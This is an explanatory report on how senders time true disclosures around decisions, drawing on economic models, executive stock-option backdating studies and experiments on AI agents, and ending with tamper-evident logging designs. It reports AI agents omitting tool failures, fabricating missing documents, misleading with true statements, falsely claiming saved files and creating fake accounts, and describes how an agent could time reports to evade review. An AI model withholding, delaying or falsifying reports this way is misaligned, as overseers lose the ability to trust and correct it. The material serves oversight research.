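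Gratton and colleagues looked for this pattern in 15 scandals involving American presidents who ran for re-election between 1977 and 2008. They classed a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed the wrongdoing, and as fake if courts or investigators cleared those involved. Most of the fake scandals appeared in the last three months before the election, while real ones were spread over the whole term. With so few cases, the difference over the full term could be due to chance (p = 0.114). It was clearer among the ten scandals in the last 60 weeks (p = 0.003).

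They also studied a much larger sample of 403 companies selling shares to the public for the first time, and followed them for five years. Companies whose shares later did worse than the market had left investors less time between announcing the sale and the first day of trading. But a weak company may need cash sooner, and the researchers say their data can't distinguish a real need to hurry from a strategic choice to do so.

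### Committing to a reporting policy

A sender may gain even more by announcing a reporting policy in advance and keeping to it. In *Dynamic Information Design*, Farhadi and Teneketzis (2020) consider a system that works until it breaks down for good. The receiver wants to detect the breakdown promptly without raising a false alarm, and the sender, who sees everything, wants to delay the alarm as long as possible. They prove that the sender's best policy is to give no information until a set time, randomise its message at that time, and tell the whole truth from then on.

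The promise of later truth persuades the receiver to tolerate the silence. Suppose a backup process has a 10% daily risk of breaking down permanently, and stopping it needlessly costs the manager as much as ten days of undetected failure. A simplified version of the model, without the random message, gives these results:

| The agent's policy | When the manager stops the process, on average |
|---|---|
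| Never report | Day 6.9 |
| Report a breakdown immediately | Day 10 |
| Stay silent until day 14.6, then report truthfully | Day 16.9 |

With no reports, the manager stops the process on day 6.9 as a precaution. If the agent credibly promises to reveal the truth on day 14.6, it becomes just worthwhile for the manager to wait. Compared with no reports, the agent gains ten more days of operation and the manager's expected costs are unchanged. A similar policy appears in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, where the receiver's action is irreversible. *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) summarises that paper's result as delayed full disclosure, which is optimal for the sender because it persuades the receiver to wait.

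The plan fails unless the agent is committed to it, because on day 14.6 an agent with bad news would prefer to stay silent. Software that sends a full report on a fixed date could provide that commitment. An overseer should therefore be wary of letting the agent propose its own reporting schedule, even one that ends in complete disclosure.

A sender can also influence the receiver by sending accurate updates more often in good times than in bad. *Timely Information for Strategic Persuasion* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2025) models a condition that switches between good and bad. The sender can't lie, but it chooses how often to report each state, within a total budget. The receiver either takes the latest update as the current state or ignores the sender. The sender's best policy is to report the bad state only as often as it must to keep the receiver listening, and to use the rest of its budget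 to report the good state.

The effect can be large. In the earlier example of the switching backups, suppose the agent has a budget of one update a day and the manager cares one and a half times as much about recognising failure as about recognising success. If the agent reports both states equally often, the manager thinks the backups are working half the time, which is correct. The agent's best policy is to send updates at a rate of 0.95 a day while the backups work and 0.05 a day while they fail. The manager then thinks they are working 81% of the time.

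Two-thirds of the failures in this example end before the agent reports them. The remaining third take 6.7 days on average to reach the manager, compared with about one day for good news. An overseer who measured the delay only in the reports received would notice that bad news arrives later but miss most of the failures.

The result holds only if the receiver doesn't interpret silence. A manager who knew the two rates would realise that three days without an update is unusual when the backups are working, and would estimate a 42% chance that they are still working.

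### News timed around option grants

Researchers have measured the timing of disclosure around a decision most thoroughly in executive pay. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, which companies usually set at the market price on the day of the grant. A lower price that day makes the option more valuable, so the executive gains if bad news comes out before the grant and good news after it. The payroll agent wants the opposite order, but both benefit from controlling which true facts come out before a particular date.

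David Yermack found the first signs of this in 620 stock option grants to chief executives between 1992 and 1994. In the 50 trading days after a grant, the companies' shares beat the market by more than 2%. In *Good Timing* (1997), he concluded that chief executives received options shortly before good news, and rejected the alternative explanation that companies had moved the announcements.

David Aboody and Ron Kasznik tested that alternative on companies that granted options at almost the same time every year, so executives had little influence over the date. Their sample covered 2,039 grants by 572 companies from 1992 to 1996. Buell (1999), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that these companies tended to release bad news before the grant and hold good news until afterwards. The pattern differed significantly from the same companies' behaviour at other times of year, so a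 general habit of releasing bad news early would not explain it. Each dollar off the share price was worth about $44,200 to a chief executive with an average grant of 65,000 options.

### Backdated grants and the two-day rule

Some of these patterns had a simpler cause. *On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004) examined 5,977 grants from 1992 to 2002. For grants with no fixed schedule, after adjusting for general market movements, share prices fell by an average of 3% in the 30 trading days before the grant and rose by almost 4% in the 30 days after.

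The part of the price changes due to the wider market, which Lie had removed, was also unusually low before the grants and high after them, compared with random dates at the same companies. Executives could hardly have predicted this part from knowing what their own company was about to announce. Lie therefore suggested that companies were choosing grant dates afterwards, by looking back for a day when the price had been low. He cautioned that insiders might have some ability to forecast the market, and that he could not tell from his statistics which companies had chosen dates this way.

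Backdating also weakens Aboody and Kasznik's result. They counted a grant as scheduled if it fell within a week of the previous year's date, which left a company two weeks to choose from. A company that looked back for the lowest price in that window would tend to pick a day after bad news and before good news, even if nobody had timed the news. The price pattern disappeared when Lie counted only grants within one day of the previous year's date.

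A change in American law provided a better test. Before 29 August 2002, executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. From that date, they had to report it within two business days. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, collected 3,735 unscheduled grants made under the new rule and compared those at large companies with similar grants from 2000 to 2002. The average abnormal return (the return beyond what market-wide factors predicted) on the day after a grant fell from 1.26% to 0.27%.

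What remained of the pattern depended on how quickly the executive filed:

| Trading days from grant to filing | Abnormal return in the 30 trading days up to the grant | Abnormal return in the 30 trading days after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −0.4% | 0.3% |
| 2 | −1.2% | 1.9% |
| 3 | −1.8% | 2.6% |
| More than 3 | −3.1% | 7.3% |

The figures in the top row are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scandals such as the collapse of Enron may have made executives more cautious around 2002, which could account for some of the overall decline. But Heron and Lie point out that this wouldn't explain the difference between prompt and late filers under the same rule. They also accept that some executives may have filed late because they procrastinated. That wouldn't explain why the share price tended to rise straight after the date written on the form.

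Enforcement was incomplete, since 21% of the grants in their sample broke the two-day limit. The University of Michigan's *Executives continue to play dating games with stock options* describes a study of more than 638,000 grants in which nearly a quarter of executives reported late, and about 10% were over a month late. Harvard Magazine's *Insider Luck* (2007) reports that the share of chief executives' grants dated on the day of the month's lowest price fell from 15% before the law to 8% after it. Chance would produce about 5%, since a month has about 21 trading days.

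### What fixed schedules changed

After backdating became public, many companies began granting options on dates fixed in advance. This ended backdating, but chief executives now knew exactly when a low share price would be most valuable. *Right on Schedule* (Daines, McQueen and Schonlau, 2018) found that prices again tended to fall before the grants and rise afterwards. It attributes this to executives temporarily depressing the price, partly by changing what their companies disclosed and when.

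The size of the effect depended on how much the chief executive stood to gain and how able he or she was to influence the price, which a coincidence between grant dates and seasonal dips in the price wouldn't explain. *Voluntary disclosures and the exercise of CEO stock options* found a similar link to incentives when executives used their options. Companies released more good news beforehand if the chief executive was about to sell the shares, and more bad news if he or she was going to keep them.

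Backdating is a form of falsification, because the company records an untrue date. Requiring prompt filing with an outside body curbed it by leaving little time to look back for a more favorable date. The same rule couldn't stop an executive from timing true news around a date known months ahead. This suggests that an outside record made within minutes would make it harder for AI agents to invent false times, but an agent could still use a published release calendar to work out when withholding information would help it most. The evidence comes from executives with large sums at stake, so it shows that curbing backdating doesn't necessarily prevent strategic timing, but not how often an AI agent would do either.

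### Changing how the decision is made

Overseers can keep the decision date secret, as they can with inspections. This would make it harder to release good news just before a decision or to submit flawed work too late for review. But Gratton and colleagues show that their results still hold when the deadline is random, so senders with something to hide would still release information later than others. Secrecy also does little to stop an agent that can withhold bad news until it sees that the approval has gone through. It also makes things harder for honest agents and colleagues, who can't plan around the date or rush important evidence in before it.

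The agent shouldn't choose the date of the decision either, even if it hides nothing. Urgun and Whitmeyer prove that, under fairly general conditions, a sender who controls both the quality of the evidence and the moment of decision does best by showing everything and choosing only when to stop. Suppose a manager initially thinks a release has a 0.5 probability of being sound, and approves it if that probability reaches 0.8. If the agent loses nothing by waiting, it can keep gathering evidence until the probability reaches 0.8. The manager will then approve 62.5% of releases, including a quarter of the flawed ones, although only half of all releases are sound.

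Kasznik suggested setting grant dates just after quarterly earnings announcements, when there is less unreleased news whose disclosure could be timed. A manager could similarly make a decision just after receiving a compulsory full report. This takes little effort, but the decision has to wait for the report, and the approach only helps with facts that the report has to include.

A *waiting period* postpones the decision until reviewers have had a fixed time to examine late evidence. In the repair example, reviewers had an 18% chance of finding a flaw in work that arrived on day 9. Five days of review after every handover would raise that to 63%, and an agent would no longer gain by handing over late. However, decisions would be slower, and an agent that wanted to stall could keep submitting new material. If late warnings also triggered the delay, an agent working to a schedule would have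 another reason to withhold them. The manager can reduce these problems by applying the waiting period only to evidence in favour of approval and letting a warning stop the release immediately. But an agent that never mentions a fault would not trigger the delay.

The manager can also make approvals reopenable, so that evidence arriving on Thursday can still reverse Wednesday's decision. The agent then gains less by withholding evidence until after the decision, but it may withhold the evidence for longer. If the manager can reopen the approval for 30 days, an agent that wants the release to stay live has a reason to keep quiet for all 30 days instead of only until Wednesday.

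Reopening therefore works best when the overseer has other ways to find the fault. If independent checks have a 5% chance of finding it each day, they have a 79% chance of finding it within 30 days. Meanwhile, customers and colleagues have to rely on a decision that may change. To limit disruption, the manager could reopen an approval only for serious faults or for evidence that the agent already had on Wednesday. The second condition requires a reliable record of when the agent learned of the evidence.

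## What AI agents have been seen to withhold or report late

The economic models assume a sender that wants to look good and plans ahead, and only experiments can show whether AI agents behave that way. Most experiments so far have tested only whether an agent mentions a failure at all. Some track what agents disclose over a longer task, and one measures how disclosure changes from round to round. None shows an agent deliberately holding back true evidence until after a decision was made.

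### Silence about failures

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. For example, the file-reading tool might be broken, or the requested document might not exist. The instructions did not encourage the agents to lie. A judge model then checked whether each agent's final response mentioned the problem.

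| Obstacle | Average share of runs in which the agent did not report it | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 63% | 28% to 98% |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76% | 55% to 90% |
| The file was unreadable, and the agent used a similar one instead | 54% | 3% to 90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the document | 72% | 30% to 98% |
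| The document did not exist | 61% | 0% to 83% |

When the document did not exist, some agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as real, in 45% of runs on average. GPT-5 never did this and always reported that the document was missing, which Guo and colleagues credit to OpenAI's work on reducing deception in that model. But GPT-5 still failed to mention a broken reading tool in 63% of runs.

Small changes to the task led models to report many more failures. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left little room to mention a broken tool. When the researchers dropped this requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. When they told the same models not to guess and to report anomalies promptly, the share fell from 64–83% to 25–50%.

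Agents also tended not to mention a failed download when they had a second task to report on. One model omitted the failure 90% of the time with the second task and 70% without it, although another model's rate barely changed. In the payroll example, a manager who asks an agent to test the software and then write the release notes may hear only about the notes.

The experiment measured omission and fabrication but not timing. Each run ended with a single final response, so the results can't distinguish an agent that would have reported the failure later from one that would never have reported it.

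### What users need to know before they decide

Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) address timing more directly in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, which examines what agents had disclosed by the time a user had to decide. They compared ordinary agents with agents that had to write private notes before each step, using simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. An agent without notes said it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer kept the order. An agent with notes didn't mention this restriction and asked only for the reason for the cancellation, and the customer confirmed the cancellation.

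To test whether such omissions caused failures, the researchers paired 214 failed runs with successful runs of the same tasks. They added the missing facts to the agent's last message before the customer's decision, then let the conversation continue. Where the agent's first change to the order or booking had been wrong, it was now right 11.7% of the time, compared with 6.1% when the researchers only made the message longer. The final outcome improved about as often with the added facts (20.3%) as with the longer message (19.0%), so missing information explains only some of the failures.

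These agents had nothing to gain from silence, so their omissions give a baseline for how often an overseer should expect to miss something important before a decision even when nobody is withholding it on purpose. Any test for deliberate delay has to show more late disclosure than this baseline. The study recorded whether information came before the decision, but not how long the agent had held it.

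### Selective reporting over longer tasks

In *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one model acted as a consultant to a start-up on 14 linked tasks while another model supervised it. The consultant had up to three attempts at each task. Random events, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrived within two weeks, added pressure. Afterwards, a third model audited the whole history for falsification, concealment and evasive answers.

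The researchers ran each of 11 models 20 times. The auditor flagged 21% of interactions for the least deceptive model, Claude Sonnet 4, and 79% for the most deceptive, an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Most of the deception was falsification. In the two models examined at different levels of pressure, deception became more common as pressure rose from low to high. At the most extreme level, GPT-4o became more honest again and often added a statement about the need for reliability.

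The supervisor placed less trust in models that deceived more. This is reassuring about falsification, which leaves contradictions that a supervisor can notice, but less so about timing. The double agent Garbo's late reports were accurate, and the Germans trusted him more because of them.

The study's best evidence on timing comes from comparing two auditors. The one that saw the full history found 7.1% more cases of deception than the one that saw only the step after each event that created pressure. Up to 12.6% of the extra cases were subtle omissions or misrepresentations that came several turns after the event. So for every 1,000 cases the second auditor found, the first would find only 71 more, and at most nine of those would be delayed in this way. The delay is also measured from the event to the deception, so it doesn't show how late an agent disclosed something.

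Agents can also mislead over a series of messages without saying anything false. In *Trilemma*, personal agents divide up work for four colleagues. Alice and Carol both privately refuse to work with Bob because of past harassment, but one of them has to. Their agents learn this from private messages and have instructions to keep such things confidential, but they face repeated questions about why they want the other task.

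Of 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims. Another 66 made only true statements but gave a reason other than their real one. A reviewer who checked only whether each sentence was true would have missed these 66, or 62% of the 107 agents that misled. Most of the remaining 28 declined to explain themselves.

A follow-up experiment shows more clearly that the motive mattered. A colleague outside the team asked Alice's agent for help at 4 p.m., and Bob then proposed a first meeting at the same time. In eight of ten runs, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol declined Bob's meeting by presenting the 4 p.m. commitment as fixed. In control runs where Alice had no objection to Bob, the commitment was just as real, but agents usually asked the other colleague to reschedule. DeepSeek V4 Flash also used the commitment as an excuse in at least six of ten runs, while Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and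 Qwen3.8 Flash did so in two at most.

*Trilemma* contains hints about the timing of disclosure but does not measure it. Agents that avoided deception commonly withheld the real reason at first and gave it later under pressure. The researchers could read the reasoning of 38 agents that disclosed it, and in every case the trigger was procedural, such as a ruling by the chair, a direct question or an approaching deadline. However, these agents had been told to protect private information, so they were partly following instructions when they stayed silent. The share of agents that disclosed the reason was 71% with no confidentiality instruction, 29% with the standard instruction and 1% with a stricter one.

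In one run, an agent came close to deliberately withholding a correction. It noticed that a claim it had just posted was false, considered correcting it, and left it in place because the claim was useful. It admitted this only to Alice.

Agents can also confess selectively. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe role-plays with small models in which some agents admitted a mistake but presented a deliberate act as an accident, while others hid the mistake and blamed unrelated causes. The tests did not involve timing, but they suggest that an overseer should check even a late admission against the record.

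### Disclosure that changed from round to round

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) measured when agents disclosed information, though to rivals and not to an overseer. Three agents each received private clues about a yes-or-no question and took turns trading a contract that paid 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if no. In half of the set-ups, they could also post public comments. A judge model later classified each comment as revealing the agent's clue, withholding it or lying about it.

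Galanis ran 3,500 of these markets in the main experiment, each lasting three, six or nine rounds. The statistical results imply the following changes in the odds that an agent withheld its clue or lied about it:

| Round | Change in the odds compared with round 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | −33% |
| 3 | −49% |
| 4 | −19% |
| 5 | −15% |
| 6 | −43% |
| 7 | −18% |
| 8 | −8% |
| 9 | −39% |

Agents were most open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds when a market might end. This looks like a strategy of keeping a secret while it is valuable and revealing it once they lose nothing by being honest.

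Galanis checked whether the agents planned ahead by looking at their last turns. Only one agent traded in each round, in a fixed order, so in a nine-round market the three agents made their last trades in rounds 7, 8 and 9. An agent that planned ahead would become more open on its last turn, because nothing it revealed then could reduce its profits. The first two agents showed at most a weak increase in openness on their last turns. The third agent became much more open in round 6 of nine-round markets, even though it would trade again in round 9 and still had a reason to withhold information.

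Galanis concludes that the agents were reacting to the round numbers 3, 6 and 9, which the instructions listed as possible lengths for a market. The third agent always traded in those rounds, so its position could also be the cause. Neither explanation involves planning, but a researcher who had run only three-round markets would have seen openness peak at the end and could easily have mistaken the pattern for a strategy.

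The agents did respond to some information about their situation. In half of the markets, Galanis told them how earlier markets had turned out, including that public comments had made no difference to accuracy. In those markets, the odds that the agents withheld information or lied were about 2.4 times as high.

These results may not hold for current systems. The analysis of comments covers models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not the stronger models that Galanis tested in April 2026. The agents were also competitors with no duty to share information, so their silence was a normal part of trading.

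### Late confessions outside the laboratory

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts with screenshots or shared transcripts from ordinary use in which AI systems seemed to act covertly or against their users' wishes. They identified 698 separate incidents from 3.4 million posts made between October 2025 and March 2026.

In several of them the truth came out late:

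- An agent using the Chinese model Kimi failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked. It pretended to be Opus for seven hours before confessing.
- The chatbot Grok spent months describing review queues and ticket numbers for edits that a user had suggested to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. It had no access to any such system, and admitted this when the user confronted it.
- Claude Opus 4.6 falsely told a user that it had saved files to disk, and repeated this when the user asked it to check. It had kept them only in its working memory, and the user lost them when the software condensed that memory.

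All three cases involve false statements, not just true ones made late. The case of the lost files is closest to the payroll example, because an accurate answer would have let the user save them in time. Grok's case is also limited as evidence because Grok made its admission after the user confronted it. The timing therefore depended on when the user became suspicious and is not a sign that Grok planned it.

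The reports also vary in quality. People can fake screenshots or leave out context, and a language model scored how convincing each post was. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score, five out of nine, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of its motive. One coding agent reportedly wrote that it had invented results "so you'd stop being angry", but a model can produce a plausible motive on request whether or not it is the real one.

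Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed an initial screening rose only 1.7-fold. The increase in incidents might reflect worse behaviour, wider use of agents or better evidence from users. The researchers couldn't tell how many uneventful conversations took place, so the figures don't give a rate.

In a more serious and better documented case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a July 2026 test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute (October 2026) described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and found that no harm resulted. Anthropic (October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

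The fake accounts are evidence that an agent can keep up a deception over several steps, because each account has to support the same false story. *Trilemma* notes that, according to the institute, agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people. But when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

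The incident is weaker evidence about reporting to overseers, because the model was using false identities to deceive an outsider during a cybersecurity test with its usual safeguards turned off. An agent that can keep up a false identity could probably also delay a report to its overseers, but the incident doesn't show that it would.

### Whether agents are becoming harder to monitor

Overseers often judge a model's motives by reading its *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities about how well people can audit, monitor and investigate AI systems, and how this may change. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces their work and connects the question to the longer, more independent tasks AI systems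 are taking on.

Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, holds the personal view that overseers can currently catch an AI system that deliberately does something bad in most cases, for example from its chain of thought or its own admission. Taylor expects this to become harder as models get better at evading oversight, understand their own situation better and do work that people struggle to follow. An admission is also a poor safeguard against delay, because it may come after the decision.

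Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed better than earlier models but was also better at avoiding monitoring. It added that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

A model's motive would be harder to establish if overseers could no longer read its reasoning. *Trilemma* already had this problem, because the companies behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 don't release the models' full chains of thought. But an overseer can still measure a disclosure lag if software outside the agent's control records when the agent received the evidence and when it passed the evidence on.

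### What the sceptics object to

Shaffer Shane and colleagues summarise several criticisms of research on *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend. One is that many experiments are artificial. Researchers sometimes write scenarios that encourage bad behaviour, and a model may then be playing a villain instead of pursuing a goal of its own.

Some of the evidence comes from more ordinary conditions than the rest. Guo and colleagues used ordinary requests and broken tools of the kind any office might have. *Trilemma* blocked most of the easy ways out and had another agent keep asking for reasons, so its figure of 107 misleading agents out of 135 is little evidence of how agents behave in normal work. *Trilemma* doesn't claim otherwise, and it cites other research finding that agents rarely scheme unprompted.

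Critics also object that the field relies too much on anecdotes. A transcript shows that a behaviour can happen, but not that it is common or has the cause people assume. Repeated runs with a control group are better evidence of cause, so the experiment with the 4 p.m. commitment is more persuasive than any single confession on X.

The hardest dispute is over whether agents intend to deceive. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents stay silent about failures without meaning to mislead anyone. Training rewards answers that look complete, and a failed tool often produces only a short error message, which the agent treats as a minor glitch. If so, clearer error messages would help a great deal, but they wouldn't stop an agent that understood the failure and chose to hide it.

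Even a readable chain of thought doesn't always show whether an agent meant to mislead. In *Trilemma*, 20 of the 41 agents that made false claims had first acknowledged in their chain of thought that the claim was false, but 18 of those 20 then argued themselves out of the doubt before posting. An overseer can still act on a late report before knowing the motive.

Artificial tests can also make agents look better than they are, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it lasts. In the institute's replays of the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often but were more likely to say that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

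The sceptics' case is strongest on timing. Researchers have good evidence that agents omit failures, and some evidence that having a motive makes agents mislead, but the only detailed measurement of timing suggests that when agents disclose things is a matter of habit rather than planning.

### A test of deliberate delay

No published experiment seems to isolate deliberate delay, though one may exist because the field moves quickly. Existing studies contain most of the components such an experiment would need.

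| Study | Is there a decision time? | Does the motive to mislead vary? | What does it record about timing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* | No | No | Nothing |
| *Thinking Is Not Telling* | Yes | No | Whether facts came before the decision |
| *LH-Deception* | No | Yes, through pressure | The step at which deception occurred |
| *Trilemma* | Yes, a staffing deadline | Yes, in the 4 p.m. experiment | What triggered a disclosure |
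| *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* | Yes, each agent's last trade | Slightly, through instructions to think ahead | The round of each disclosure |

A new experiment could use the payroll example and vary only what the agent knows about the decision date. In every run, the agent has the goal of keeping the release on schedule, receives the same failing test result on Monday, and can message the manager at any time. Researchers randomly set the agent's calendar to show the approval on Wednesday afternoon, on Friday afternoon or with no date. Separate software measures the disclosure lag, which is the time between the result reaching the agent and the manager receiving a message that describes the fault.

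Using two dates guards against the mistake that Galanis avoided. If an agent reports on Thursday after a Wednesday decision, it may have been waiting for the approval, or it may simply send a summary every Thursday. Moving the decision to Friday separates these explanations:

| Explanation | Decision on Wednesday | Decision on Friday | No date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt reporting | Reports on Monday | Reports on Monday | Reports on Monday |
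| Saving findings for the decision | Reports just before it | Reports just before it | No clear pattern |
| A weekly summary | Reports on Thursday | Reports on Thursday | Reports on Thursday |
| Deliberate delay | Reports just after it | Reports just after it | Reports late or never |
| Permanent omission | Never reports | Never reports | Never reports |

The average lag alone would not be enough to identify a misleading agent, because an honest agent that saves its findings for the approval meeting would also report two days later if the meeting were postponed by two days. Researchers therefore have to check whether each report arrives before or after the decision, as well as how long it took.

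The run has to continue well past Friday, or a report planned for the weekend would look like a permanent omission. The agent also shouldn't receive a notice that the manager has approved the release. If it did, it could wait for the notice in all three groups, and knowing the date would make no difference. Some agents will never report the fault and so will have no lag, and researchers should count them separately, since leaving them out could make a model that withholds faults look prompt.

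Two further comparisons would help identify the motive. In the first, the agent receives good news on Monday instead, such as proof that a suspected fault is harmless. If it also reports this after the decision, it is probably just slow. In the second, the agent has no goal of keeping to the schedule, like the agents in *Trilemma* whose user had no objection to Bob. If the delay disappears when the goal is removed, that would be much better evidence of strategy than the delay alone.

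If agents reported good news after the decision 10% of the time and bad news 20% of the time, the test would need about 200 runs with each kind of news to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers should spread the runs across different faults, companies and ways of wording the task, because repeating one story 200 times would mostly show how a model handles that story.

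## Logs that fix when something was known

An agent that keeps its own log decides when to write in it. If its first entry about the payroll fault is from Thursday, the manager knows when the agent reported the fault, but not when it found it. The software around the agent can keep a better record by logging every tool call, opened file and test result as it happens. That log shows the failing test on Monday, regardless of what the agent writes later.

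### What the log has to capture

A list of an agent's actions isn't enough to show when the agent learned something, because the evidence is in the replies it received. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records an agent's database query but not what the database returned, so an auditor couldn't tell what the agent had learned.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that intercepts each tool call and stores eight kinds of information about it. These include the action the agent proposed, the command that ran, the documents and earlier results the agent drew on, and any approval by a person. The recorder also stores what the tool returned rather than the agent's interpretation of it.

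Part of Monday's log for the payroll agent might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:01 | The agent starts the payroll tests |
| 14:03 | The test software returns one failure: a customer can read another customer's records |
| 14:06 | The agent opens the file that controls access to records |
| 14:09 | The agent sends the manager a report about misaligned columns |

The knowledge time is 14:03. Agent software often shortens long outputs before passing them to the model, so the recorder has to log the version the model received. Otherwise the log might show the agent receiving a line that the software had cut.

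### Linking the entries

Anyone who can edit this log could change Monday to Thursday. A *hash function* makes such changes detectable. It turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the *hash*. Nobody can feasibly find two documents with the same hash. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters the 14:03 entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the 14:06 entry, and they would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change.

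Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but not at the final entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash. It also never revealed tampering when they produced a second version of the log that was consistent throughout. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that logs every decision about an agent's tool use, has the same limit, and only a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere can reveal that someone rewrote the whole log.

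Checking a chain is also slow, since an auditor has to go through every entry between the one in question and a hash the auditor trusts. A *Merkle tree* makes checking faster. The recorder hashes each entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. This last hash, the *digest*, depends on every entry.

With the four entries above, the manager can prove that the 14:03 entry is in the log by showing that entry, the hash of the 14:01 entry, and the combined hash of the last two. Anyone can recompute the digest from these and compare. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, are enough for one entry among a million. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a tree-based log of 80 million events in which about 3 KB of data could prove that any one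 event was present. They estimated that a hash chain might need 800 MB.

Crosby and Wallach also show how to prove that a list of log entries is complete. The test software labels each failed test, and each branch of the tree carries the label if anything beneath it does. A manager who asks for all failures then receives a list and a proof that the log contains no others. This would help against an agent that runs an unreliable test ten times and reports only the pass. The method depends on the test software applying the labels correctly.

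### A digest every ten minutes

The recorder deposits its digests with an outside party to stop anyone from rewriting the whole log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a tamper-evident log is not enough if the organisation that runs the agent also keeps the log, because outsiders still have to trust that organisation. The outside party could be a time-stamping company, a public log or a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party. They think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits.

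Suppose the recorder submits a digest every ten minutes. The 14:10 digest covers the failing test result, so it proves that the entry existed by 14:10. Until then, whoever controls the recorder could still change anything written since 14:00. The digest doesn't prove that the test failed recently, because it would be just as valid if someone had entered a week-old failure at 14:09.

An unpredictable value in a log sets the earliest time at which later entries could have been made. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, explain that a document that reports an unpredictable event can be shown to come after it. Suppose a public service publishes a new random number at 14:00 and the recorder adds it to the chain. Every later entry depends on that number, so nobody could have produced the 14:03 entry, with its link to the chain,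 before 14:00. The entry was therefore made between 14:00 and 14:10.

This still shows only when someone made the entry, and the evidence could be older. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) warn that if time can pass between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp is only evidence that nobody has back-dated the document. They make an exception where stamping is part of creating the record. Their example is a telephone switch that needs information from the previous call before it can process the next one, so a call can't be dated earlier or later than it happened. A recorder can do the same by adding each test result to the chain before passing it to the agent.

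An agent can misstate a lag by moving either its knowledge time or its disclosure time, and it can also pass off an old result as new. Different parts of the log expose these false claims:

| False claim | What contradicts it |
|---|---|
| The agent found the fault on Thursday | Monday's 14:10 digest covers an entry that shows the failing result reaching the agent |
| The agent reported the fault on Tuesday | Tuesday's log matches the digests lodged that day and contains no such report |
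| A passing test result is from this morning | The test output doesn't contain this morning's random number |

The check for old results works only if the test software includes the random number in the test's output. If the recorder added the number to the log entry instead, a week-old passing result would look new.

In this example, the log fixes each time to within ten minutes and the lag to within twenty. That is too coarse to show which came first if the manager approved the release five minutes after the result arrived. But the chain also preserves the order of its entries, so if the recorder logs the approval in the same chain, the manager can see that the result reached the agent first, even if the clocks were wrong.

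Haber and Stornetta saw another advantage in stamping everything routinely. By the time anyone at a company realises which documents are incriminating, it is too late to change them. Similarly, the payroll agent would have only seven minutes to alter the log between receiving the failing result and the 14:10 digest, and it would need access that it shouldn't have.

### Keeping the outside party honest

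The outside party could also agree to certify a false time. Haber and Stornetta propose two protections, one of which links the certificates that a time-stamping service issues. Each certificate contains details of the previous customer's request, and the service tells each customer who came next. To back-date a document, the service would have to change certificates that other customers already hold. It can't post-date a document either, because it doesn't yet know which requests will come just before the false time.

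A dishonest service could still invent a chain of customers long enough to satisfy anyone who checked. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later described another attack on the scheme, using collusion. It also reported that a rival scheme let users include a time in the stamp but gave no way to recover that time when checking the stamp.

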